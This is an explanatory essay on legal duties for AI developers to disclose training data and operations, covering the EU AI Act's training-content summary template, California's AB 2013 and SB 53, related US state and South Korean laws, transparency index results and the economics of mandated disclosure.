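# Enforcing AI transparency with fines and mandatory disclosure of training data and operations

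## What AI transparency duties are and why developers resist them

AI transparency duties legally require companies that build artificial intelligence to disclose how they build it and how it performs in use. Some cover training data, meaning the text, images, code and other material from which an AI model learns. Others cover operations, such as the tests a company ran before release or the accidents it has had since. Until recently, companies decided how much of this to publish. The European Union, South Korea and several American states have now passed laws imposing such duties, and regulators or courts can fine a company that fails to disclose or misleads.

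Most of these laws apply to the developer, the company or body that trains and releases a model (called the "provider" in EU law). They mainly cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language model behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. American statutes use the term "foundation model" for much the same thing. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public collection of AI laws, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general output, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks.

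### From raw data to a released model

A developer first collects training data. Some of it is public, including pages that automated crawlers copy from the web. Some comes from users of the developer's products, some is licensed from publishers and online platforms, and some comes from people the developer pays to write or label examples. A growing share is synthetic, meaning other models generated it. The developer filters and cleans all this data before training starts.

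A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers feed the model a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the model produces fluent text. The weights don't store the training data in a searchable form, although the model can reproduce passages that appeared often in the data. The developer then trains the model further on smaller sets of sample answers, human ratings and exercises with checkable solutions, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. After testing, the developer releases the model in its own app, through a paid connection that other companies use, or as weights that anyone can download (an "open-weight" model).

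At each stage the developer holds information that it could disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides this information into 100 indicators: 34 about the resources that went into a model, 30 about the model itself and 36 about its distribution and use. The data indicators include the five largest sources of each kind, the crawler's name and how a website can refuse it, and the pay and location of the people who produced examples. The design indicators cover the model's architecture, the stages of training, and the computing power, energy and water used in training. The testing indicators cover what the developer measured before release, whether outsiders could repeat the measurement, and how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, since a model trained on the test questions will score too well. Other indicators cover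 the number of users, the countries they live in, the largest government contracts, and failures such as security breaches and misuse.

Five audiences want this information, and each can use a different part of it. The public sees only what a developer posts openly, while regulators can also receive material that would be unsafe to publish. Under SB 53, for instance, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally, and the state exempts those summaries from its public records law. Companies building on a model need to know its limits before they put it into a hiring tool or a medical product. Researchers need enough detail to repeat a test, which usually means the code and the exact prompts. People affected by a decision, such as a loan applicant rejected by a bank's software, need an explanation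 of their own case, and a general description of the training data provides little of that.

### Secrecy, opacity and the motives on each side

Two obstacles keep these audiences from getting the information, and they call for different remedies. One is corporate secrecy, in which a developer chooses to withhold information it has. When OpenAI released its GPT-5 models in August 2025, its published description of their training data was a single sentence, which Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reprints. The sentence mentions information "publicly available on the internet", information from third parties, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI presumably knows who the third parties are but chose not to name them.

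Technical opacity is the difficulty of working out from a model, even with full access to it, what it learned from or why it acts as it does. Alibaba publishes the weights of its flagship model, so anyone can download it and inspect every number in it. But nobody can look up a particular novel among those numbers, or confidently trace an answer to the pages that shaped it. Alibaba's engineers could search their training files to find out whether the novel was included, but they would find it nearly as hard as an outsider would to trace the answer.

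Fines work against secrecy because they make it more expensive to keep a list of sources private. They can't produce an explanation that nobody has, and if a law requires one, developers will probably submit confident guesses. Developers also have some interest in blurring the difference between withholding information and not having it, because a regulator will more readily forgive a company that cannot answer than one that refuses to.

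Developers usually defend secrecy on competitive grounds. Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill*, a law firm's note on the training data statute AB 2013, describes this as a common objection in contract negotiations, where vendors regard their model weights, their logic and the specifics of their training data as proprietary. The objection has some merit, because a rival who learned which sources a developer had paid for, and how it filtered and mixed them, could copy those choices without paying for the experiments behind them. Open Future, a European think tank, rejects the argument as it applies to the public summary of training content that developers must publish under the EU AI Act. It argues that the major developers all train on more or less the same publicly available material, so a completed summary would give away no trade secret.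 This is an inference, since the three developers it examined had not published such summaries. It is also weaker for licensed, human-written and synthetic data, where developers have more room to differ.

Security is a stronger reason for withholding some items than others. A detailed account of how a developer guards its unreleased weights would help a thief. It is harder to see what a thief would gain from knowing the languages in a training set or the total amount of text. SB 53 therefore lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

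Developers also have reason to fear that disclosure will lead to lawsuits, because a list of sources identifies possible claimants. Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion in 2025. Open Future suggests timing as a further motive. The AI Act's duties applied to new models from August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, could not enforce them for another year, so each developer could wait for a competitor to publish first.

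People want disclosure for different reasons. Copyright holders need to know whether a developer used their work before they can ask for payment or sue, and helping them is a stated purpose of the AI Act's public summary. Privacy advocates worry about personal information in training data, including what people type into chatbots without realising that the developer may train on it. Publishing the raw data would expose the same people again, so privacy is also a reason not to publish it. On safety, California's legislature found when it passed SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. AB 2013 is also meant to help consumers. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, its disclosures should let people "compare competing systems and services" and guard against the weaknesses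 of the one they choose.

### How open developers are now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed measurement of what developers disclose. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published three editions, the first in October 2023 and the third in December 2025. For the third, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 on their flagship models, out of 100 points. They asked each company for a transparency report, and seven of the 13 wrote one. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers gathered public information, used an AI agent to look for documents they had missed, and checked everything it found by hand. They then went over the results with the companies, which could clarify their practices or disclose more. Most points reward disclosure rather than the practice disclosed, so a company that reports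 high water use scores as well as one that reports low use.

The average score was 40.69. The top group, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36. Mistral scored 18, and Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own summary, Midjourney and xAI shared no information about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks.

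IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and it gives auditors and other external bodies access to the data. So full disclosure is commercially possible, at least for a company like IBM, whose customers are other businesses. The type of customer seems to matter a good deal. The website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points on data, computing power and other inputs as the remaining nine.

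The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, but these scores are not directly comparable because the researchers changed their method both times. In 2024 they began to score reports that companies wrote specially for the index, and previously unpublished information in those reports accounted for much of the improvement. In 2025 they rewrote the indicators and made several of them stricter, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta, which dropped from 60 to 31, released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 74% of those the researchers approached agreed to write a report, compared with 30% in 2025, though the 2025 list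 was longer and included new companies.

Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models and how that use affects society. Six of the 13, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and components. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Companies that publish their models' weights can still disclose little else. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish theirs, and they scored 32 and 26. The pattern had not changed by August 2026, when Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

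Companies received these scores while under very little legal pressure. The AI Office had no enforcement powers in 2025, and California's two statutes took effect only in January 2026. Voluntary promises had done little to improve disclosure of training data in particular. OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which committed them to publish the summary, but Open Future judged that what each had published about its data fell far short of the official template. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly for disclosures such as usage policies. They expect no improvement from market forces on many of the most opaque topics.

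### The main laws

Seven laws impose most of the duties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older than today's models and gives people rights when an organisation handles their personal data, whether or not AI is involved. The AI Act adds duties specific to AI. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office gained its powers to investigate and fine on 2 August 2026, and developers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. California's AB 2013 covers generative systems released as far back as the start of 2022, according to the legislative digest that CalMatters reproduces.

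SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois apply to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, and place heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a de facto national standard, whereas Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. The laws' nearly identical definitions favour the first reading, but the two later laws add requirements. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the same statement and a yearly independent audit.

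South Korea's law mainly requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with AI, and companies with very large systems must also assess and reduce risk. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* reports that the government will generally not impose fines for at least the first year. Maximum fines elsewhere vary widely. New York and Illinois cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, and the GDPR's top cap is the higher of €20 million or 4%.

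As of December 2026 the duties stand as follows.

| Law | Who is covered | What is disclosed | To whom | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Organisations handling personal data of people in the EU | What data they use, why and from where; the logic of significant, fully automated decisions | The individuals concerned; regulators on request | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act (EU) | Developers of general-purpose models; for notices and labels, businesses offering or using certain AI systems | Technical documentation; guidance for companies building on the model; public summary of training content; AI notices and labels | AI Office; those companies; the public; users | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2026 for most notices and labels |
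| AB 2013 (California) | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Documentation of training data | The public | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Safety framework; report on each new model; serious incidents; internal risk summaries | The public; Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As SB 53, plus ownership | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
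| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | As in California | As SB 53, plus ownership and a yearly independent audit | The public; the state emergency management agency; the attorney general | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Businesses offering AI in Korea, including foreign ones | Advance notice of generative or high-impact AI; labels on AI output | Users | 22 January 2026 |

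## Decide what each disclosure is for and how deep it must go

Anyone drafting a disclosure law has to answer an old objection from economics that no law is needed. The argument is that companies with good news will publish it, and customers will assume the worst of companies that publish nothing.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the point with a seller of apples. Buyers can see that a closed box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or label it vaguely, but may not lie. A buyer who reads "at least six" concludes the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. A buyer who sees no label concludes the box is empty. Any seller with apples therefore does best to state the true number.

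Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, published the same year, reaches the same result through an argument about averages. If sellers of differing quality all stay silent, buyers can't tell them apart and treat each one as average for the group. Any seller who is better than average then gains by disclosing their quality, which lowers the average of those still silent and gives the next-best seller a reason to disclose too. Economists call this "unravelling". It stops only when the remaining silent sellers are all equally bad, at which point buyers can infer their quality from their silence.

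### Why developers can stay silent

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, lists eight assumptions that unravelling depends on, and several of them fail for AI. If unravelling worked for AI, customers would already be avoiding the developers with the lowest transparency scores, and a mandate would only add paperwork.

One is that buyers will pay more for any improvement in quality. Take a novelist who suspects that a developer trained its model on her book without permission. She cares where the training data came from, but the model's customers want good prose and may even prefer a model that learned from her book. A developer that left it out would earn nothing extra by saying so. Where customers do care, developers disclose more, as unravelling would predict. That may explain why companies selling mainly to businesses score higher, since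 their customers have reason to worry about inheriting a legal problem.

Everyone must also rank quality the same way. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains why a company may say nothing when it is unsure what its audience prefers. For example, a developer that announced it had trained on millions of recent books would please some customers but increase its risk of being sued.

The theory also assumes that disclosure is free. Dranove and Jin report that when it is costly, only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose. For developers, the largest cost is probably the risk of lawsuits. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a developer may rationally prefer a modest penalty for silence to far larger liability under copyright or privacy law. In theory, if cost is the only reason for silence, forcing everyone to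 disclose does more harm than good. But that result fits costs that use up resources, such as testing and certification, whereas damages transfer money from the developer to the author.

Grossman also assumes that buyers can verify a seller's statement at no cost after the sale, as they would by counting the apples. Milgrom acknowledges that his model goes further, since buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". But someone reading a developer's list of data sources cannot see what the developer left off.

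Competitors may also all prefer not to disclose. Dranove and Jin observe that cigarette makers were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, although some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because disclosure would have reduced demand for every brand. A developer with relatively clean data has a similar reason not to describe it if doing so would draw attention to how the whole industry collects text. Customers also can't penalize a company for withholding information unless they notice that it is missing. Restaurants rarely displayed their hygiene reports until regulators required them to.

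A final assumption is that sellers know the quality of what they sell. A developer that has copied trillions of words from the web may never have checked how much personal information they contain, and a badly drafted mandate could discourage it from checking. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work on this problem, with the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings. A law on training data should therefore require developers to create and keep certain records as well as publish what they already know.

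So there is a case for a mandate, although mandates can have bad effects even when companies comply. When some American states began to publish death rates for hospitals and surgeons, the hospitals and surgeons had a reason to avoid the sickest patients. A company that must disclose one aspect of quality may also neglect the others. Both problems are reasons to settle what a disclosure is for before deciding what goes into it.

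### Five levels, and what a novelist learns at each

Shen and colleagues at Stanford sort data disclosures into five levels. Two are documents about the data, and three give access to the data itself.

A **dataset description** (level 1a) gives the amount of data, the types of source, whether the data includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material, and how the developer prepared and filtered it. The novelist might learn that the developer used books and that some are under copyright. This tells her very little. Copyright protects a book from the moment the author writes it, so almost any large collection of recent books will contain protected ones.

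**Supply chain information** (level 1b) covers when and from whom the developer collected data, what it licensed or bought, which vendors it hired, what the contracts allow, and who labelled the examples and for what pay. If the developer names the novelist's publisher as a source, she can ask the publisher which titles the deal covered. If it names a collection with a public catalogue, she can look herself up. She still won't know whether the developer used the whole collection or dropped her book before training.

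With **membership access** (level 2a), she submits her book, or a passage from it, and gets a yes or no answer to her question. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) point out in *Sufficiently detailed?* that researchers have already built indexes of large training collections in which people can look up names, addresses and phone numbers. This counters a possible objection from developers that their data is too large to search.

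Deciding what counts as a match is harder. If she searches for a famous sentence from her novel, she may find it in a newspaper review even though the developer never had the book. A search for exact wording will miss a translation, a paraphrase or a copy full of typing errors. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which language models combined fragments to reproduce passages whose word sequences appeared nowhere in their training data. A developer could use this to train on an altered text and still truthfully answer "no" under an exact-match rule. A law that grants membership access therefore has to specify how long a matching passage must be, how many differences it may contain, and whether translations count.

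**Subset access** (level 2b) provides part of the data, such as samples from each stage of training or the prompts that a developer used to generate synthetic text. This is less useful to the novelist than a yes-or-no answer. If the developer releases a random 1% of its documents, a single copy of her book has only a one in a hundred chance of appearing, so she can conclude almost nothing from its absence.

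**Full access** (level 2c) would let her, or an expert she hires, search everything and find the translations, excerpts and duplicates. It would also expose to her every other author's work and whatever personal information the developer had collected. She still couldn't tell from the data alone how far her book had shaped the model's writing, because of the model's technical opacity.

What the novelist needs depends on the right she wants to enforce. Under EU copyright law, as Warso and colleagues explain, a developer may mine a work for data if it has lawful access to the work and the author has not opted out. A "yes" from a membership query shows only that the developer had her book. She needs supply chain information to learn whether its copy was lawful and whether it respected her opt-out. Neither level of disclosure is much use to her without the other. In the United States, if courts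 treat training as fair use, which copyright law permits without payment, even a complete answer will not protect her.

### Matching each purpose to a level

Shen and colleagues do the same for five purposes, identifying the shallowest disclosure that would serve each. The table gives the main results.

| Purpose | What someone wants to know | Minimum disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Whether the data includes personal information | Dataset description and supply chain |
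| Privacy | Whether it includes a particular person's name or likeness | Membership access |
| Data quality | Whether the developer gathered varied data and cleaned it | Dataset description and supply chain |
| Data quality | Whether the data is representative | Subset or full access |
| Copyright | Whether the developer used a particular work | Membership access |
| Copyright | Whether the developer complied with licensing law | Supply chain |
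| Valid evaluations | Whether the developer kept test questions out of the data | Dataset description |
| Valid evaluations | Whether a particular test question is in the data | Membership access |
| Data workers | Whether workers received fair pay, and whether any were children or forced labourers | Supply chain |

A description can answer most questions about the data as a whole, but questions about one person, one book or one test question require membership access. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the difference between a law's stated aim and the disclosures it requires. The laws they examine mostly require only descriptions and supply chain information, which is not enough to answer questions about a single person or item, or to check whether the data is representative.

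The EU's AI Act has such a gap within a single recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles. Under Recital 107, the public summary of training data is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Developers could, for example, list their main data collections. An author who wants to enforce her rights needs to know whether her own book was used, and she may not be able to find that out from such a list. California's AB 2013 has a similar gap, since it requires developers to state whether their datasets include copyrighted material but not whose.

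Warso and colleagues note that people in Europe have a right to access the data an organisation holds about them. This comes close to a membership query about oneself, so Shen and colleagues slightly overstate when they say that no current policy mandates membership access. The right remains difficult to use in practice. Some developers have answered that they cannot specify what personal data their training sets contain, although a task force of European data protection authorities rejected technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. Authors have no equivalent right to ask whether a training set contains a book.

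Part of the problem with data quality is that disclosure may be the wrong tool for it. To check whether a dataset represents a country's patients, an auditor needs a large random sample of it. But a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model that treats patients fairly. A developer can compensate for unbalanced data by giving extra weight to examples from a small group during training, and later choices can make a model unfair even if its data was balanced. If the aim is fair treatment, a law would do better to require results from tests of the finished model.

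Evaluations raise the matching problem again. A developer's description of how it removed test questions from its training data is enough for a reader who trusts the developer. A researcher who doubts a particular score needs to search the training data for the questions, and will have the same difficulty finding reworded copies as the novelist had finding translations.

A law meant to protect data workers has to specifically require companies to disclose pay and job security, because that information exists only in contracts and payrolls. Journalists found that Kenyan workers who labelled text for a large AI company had done traumatic work without job security. Even full access to the resulting dataset would not show what those workers earned.

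A legislature can close a specification gap by requiring deeper disclosure or by stating a more modest aim. Better techniques might also let outsiders confirm facts about training data without seeing it, though Shen and colleagues consider these techniques unfinished research. In the meantime, a law can set different levels of disclosure for different audiences, as IBM already does voluntarily with its auditors.

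### Whether anyone will use the information

A disclosure can be deep enough for its purpose and still change nothing. The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) make the best-known case that this is the normal outcome in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, on subjects from payday loans to dog breeding. They then surveyed studies of whether such rules help people make better decisions, and concluded that the rules generally don't. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, says more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

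Their explanation is that too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose the correct information, companies must assemble it and present it clearly, and members of the public must find, read, understand and act on it. People have little interest in doing any of this. The two scholars counted 49 disclosure documents in a typical American mortgage. Each new disclosure also competes with the others for attention, so one that would be useful alone may go unread.

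Ben-Shahar and Schneider also describe harms of mandated disclosure, some of which apply readily to AI. Collecting and publishing information costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, which favours the large one. New York City took account of this by applying its calorie-labelling rule only to chains of 15 or more restaurants, and California's SB 53 similarly places its heavier duties on developers with high revenue. A disclosure law can also let legislators feel that they have dealt with a problem when they haven't. In their later essay, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they advise policymakers to ask which problems need a serious regulatory response and what response would help. On this view, a legislature that wants authors to be paid could legislate about payment.

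The critique applies to fewer disclosures than its slogans suggest. Ben-Shahar and Schneider define their subject as standard, pre-packaged information that a company must give inexperienced people to help them choose wisely. That definition covers AB 2013's aim of helping consumers compare AI systems, but not a report of a serious safety incident to a state agency. In *TMI?*, a review of their book on the subject, Bubb (2015) finds them convincing about disclosures meant to support careful personal decisions. But he rejects a general presumption against disclosure and calls for tests of which disclosures work.

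Other critics reply that regulators and specialists can use information that ordinary readers cannot. In *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Eric Orts points to the certified accounts that American companies must publish. Few people read them, but they help investors and government lawyers act against companies that lie. Orts also cites the reports that large financial institutions must send to the Federal Reserve, which employs people to read them. He considers both likely successes but does not measure their effects. His examples therefore weaken the claim that disclosure always fails, but they do not show how often it works. Shen and colleagues accept that a complete account of training data would overwhelm most consumers, and want lawmakers to require disclosures written for journalists, academics and non-profit groups who can interpret them.

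Ben-Shahar and Schneider anticipated this reply. They doubted that the intermediaries' versions were any easier for consumers to use than the originals, and observed that an expert's vigilance doesn't always protect anyone else. Their example is a clause in the American cable company Comcast's contract that let customers keep their right to sue if they wrote in within 30 days. The few who read the clause could benefit, but everyone else still gave up that right. Similarly, a setting that lets users stop a chatbot's developer from training on their conversations protects only those who use it. But if a researcher finds a flaw in a developer's safety report and the developer fixes it, every user benefits. Disclosures that allow one reader's scrutiny to protect everyone are better candidates for a mandate.

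The novelist is in a stronger position than the consumers in these studies. She has one question and a strong motive for asking it, since a legal claim may depend on the answer. An authors' society could submit queries for thousands of members at once, without any of them having to read a technical report.

In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 disclosure policies and offered a practical test of whether such policies work. As Shen and colleagues summarise it, an effective policy gives people information that changes what they do, which in turn changes what the disclosing companies do in the way the policy intended. It must also suit its users and be able to last. Many of the policies failed because the information was poor or companies found loopholes.

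Applying this test to AI shows where a disclosure duty is likely to fail. A consumer who reads that a model was trained on copyrighted books may want to switch to another, but most developers train on as much of the internet as they can, so there may be no model of similar quality trained without such books. A novelist who learns that her work was used can demand payment or withdraw it from future training, and if enough authors do so, a developer may find it cheaper to buy licences.

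A developer can still defeat the purpose of a disclosure rule by over-declaring. After American law required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because declaring too much is less risky for a company than declaring too little. A developer can likewise protect itself by stating that any of its datasets may contain copyrighted or personal material. It has much less room to do this when it must answer yes or no about a particular book.

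## Write the duty to disclose training data

The EU and California have the two main laws that require developers to publish a description of their training data. The EU set out the duty in one sentence of law and then wrote a detailed form for developers to fill in. California listed twelve topics in its statute and left the format to the developer.

### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, following a template from the AI Office. This applies to free and open-source models too, although the Act exempts them from some other duties. Recital 107 suggests that the summary list the main data collections and describe the other sources in prose.

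The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* in July 2025, after the AI Office consulted on the template in 2024 and received more than 430 responses. Developers must use the template, as the Commission confirms in its answers to common questions, whereas the code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. The summary covers every stage of training but need not cover documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

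The template has three sections. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model, and gives the overall size of the training data in bands. For text, the developer ticks under 1 billion tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The dividing lines are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and for video. The bands are so wide that the top of the middle band for text is 10,000 times the bottom. The developer also states the languages covered, the general types of content, such as fiction or source code, and the date it last collected data.

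The second section covers the data sources, and the detail required depends on the kind of source. For free public datasets compiled by someone else, the developer must name and link to each "large" one and can describe the rest in general terms. A dataset is large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type (text, for example) used in training. Developers measure its size after filtering and may not split a dataset to get under the threshold. At most 33 datasets of any type can exceed 3%, so each list will be short.

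For web pages it collected itself, the developer names its crawlers, gives their purpose and dates, and describes how they treat paywalls and sites that refuse crawlers. It also lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. In *EU Training Data Transparency*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, supported listing the top domains because web data is hard to document in other ways. It noted that 20 domains supplied 15% of the data in one Google DeepMind dataset. But a domain means a name like "example.com", so an entry for a blogging platform doesn't reveal which blogs the developer copied. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain.

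The template requires the least disclosure for licensed data. The developer states only whether it has licences from rights holders or their representatives, and for what types of content. The Commission reasons that rights holders already know about these agreements because they are parties to them. A publisher that signed a deal knows about it, but its authors may not. The template also counts licences from collecting societies and content aggregators, which are further removed from the people who wrote the works. For private datasets from other third parties, such as data brokers, the developer names only those already publicly known and describes the others.

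For user data, the developer must state whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and describe those products. For synthetic data, it must name any publicly available general-purpose models that generated the data. It must also give information about any unreleased models it used, partly so that it can't hide a data source by passing the data through one of those models. The final category covers everything else, including scanned books and examples written by paid workers.

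In the third section, on processing, the developer describes how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. Open Future, which had helped write a more demanding alternative, argues in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) that this section is too vague, because a developer could comply by writing that it used "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms".

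Open Future also found the domain list requirement ambiguous. Developers must rank domains "in a representative manner across all modalities" (text, images, audio and video). This could mean a separate ranking for each type of content or a single combined one, and the template does not specify how to compare the size of a video with that of an article. In a combined ranking, the main sources of one type could push those of another off the list. Requiring one list per type would fix the problem.

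Several rules limit repetition. A developer can use the same summary for several models if the contents would be identical. If it builds different versions on one base model, each version's summary covers only the additional data and links to the base model's summary. If another company modifies a model so heavily that it becomes the legal provider of the result, its summary names the original model and describes only the data used for the modification.

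A developer must publish the summary on its own website, and wherever else it publicly distributes the model, by the day it puts the model on the EU market. If it continues to train the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a material difference.

Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. They may leave out information that is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, provided they disclose and justify the gaps. Before the deadline, a reader who follows the links from a modified model may find no summary of the original. Open Future warns that a developer could extend the delay by presenting a new version, such as a "4.5", as an update to an old model. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but the timeline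 in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, still shows the rules for general-purpose models applying from August 2025.

### California's twelve items

AB 2013, now section 3111 of the California Civil Code, requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites. It must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers:

1. their sources or owners
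2. how they further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be in general ranges
4. the types of data points, meaning the labels used or, for unlabelled data, its general characteristics
5. whether they include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
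8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and for what purpose
10. the period of collection, and whether it is continuing
11. the dates the developer first used them
12. whether the developer used synthetic data generation

Six of the twelve items in California's AB 2013 begin with "whether", so a developer can answer them with yes or no. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the statute never defines "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism. It is also unclear what a data point is. Another law firm, Goodwin (2025), reads "data" in the statute as covering anything from raw information to whole copyrightable works, so one developer might count tokens and another documents, making their figures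 impossible to compare.

The first item has a similar weakness. A developer could answer "sources or owners" by naming each publisher it paid, or by writing "publicly available websites and licensed third-party content". Most readers would learn nothing from the second answer, but the developer could argue that it complies because the statute says "high-level". xAI has challenged the whole statute in court.

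On paper, California is stricter than the EU in some respects. Developers must disclose the dates they first used the datasets and say whether the datasets contain personal information. California has no size threshold for naming datasets and no lighter rule for small firms. The documentation must include the twelve items but is "not limited to" them, though this wording adds little in practice because a developer can't tell what else the state expects.

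The law applies to both free and paid systems. According to Perkins Coie, a "developer" includes anyone who designs, produces or substantially modifies a system for public use. The three exceptions are systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and systems developed for national security or defence that are available only to federal bodies.

Developers had to post documentation for systems dating back to 2022 by the day California's law took effect, and must post it again before each new release or substantial modification. Unlike the EU, California allowed no extra time for older systems and makes no provision for missing records. A developer that kept poor records in 2022 therefore has to reconstruct them or answer vaguely.

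### One model described under both laws

Suppose a large company called Northgate releases Heron, a text model trained on 12 trillion tokens. Both names are invented. The data came from five kinds of source:

- 3 trillion tokens from 42 public datasets, two of which make up nearly all of the total
- 6.6 trillion from Northgate's own crawl of 20 million domains
- 0.6 trillion licensed from three publishers
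- 0.3 trillion from users of its chatbot and email service
- 1.5 trillion of synthetic text from an unreleased Northgate model

The table shows the minimum Northgate could publish and still comply with each law. The California column is based on a lenient reading of "high-level".

| Source | EU summary | California documentation | What a reader would still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the two large ones; a general description of the other 40 | "Publicly available datasets" | The names of the small datasets |
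| Web crawl | 2 million domain names; the crawler's name, behaviour and dates | "Publicly available websites"; dates | Which pages Northgate used, and how much came from each site |
| Licensed text | "Yes, text" | "Licensed: yes" | The publishers, the titles and the terms |
| User data | "Yes"; the chatbot and email service | "Personal information: yes" | Whose messages, and how many |
| Synthetic text | Information about the unreleased model | "Synthetic data: yes" | How much there was, and which works influenced it |

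In the EU, Northgate would tick "more than 10 trillion tokens", as would a developer that trained a model on 40 trillion. In California, it could choose its own range. Neither law would require it to disclose that 5% of the total was licensed text and 12.5% was synthetic text.

Suppose the novelist's book is in one of the 40 small datasets, a collection of 100,000 novels. At around 130,000 tokens each, they come to 13 billion tokens. The EU threshold for naming a public dataset is 3% of 3 trillion tokens, or 90 billion, so the collection would need nearly 700,000 novels before Northgate had to name it. Northgate could describe it as "English-language fiction, including copyrighted works", and the novelist would have no dataset name to look up.

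Under a percentage threshold, a dataset counts as unimportant if it is small relative to the rest. Books take up little space compared with web pages, and the size needed to reach the threshold rises as a developer adds more public data. A drafter who wants to help authors could require developers to name every dataset above a fixed size, or every dataset known to contain whole books. California has no threshold, which would help the novelist if a court read "sources or owners" strictly.

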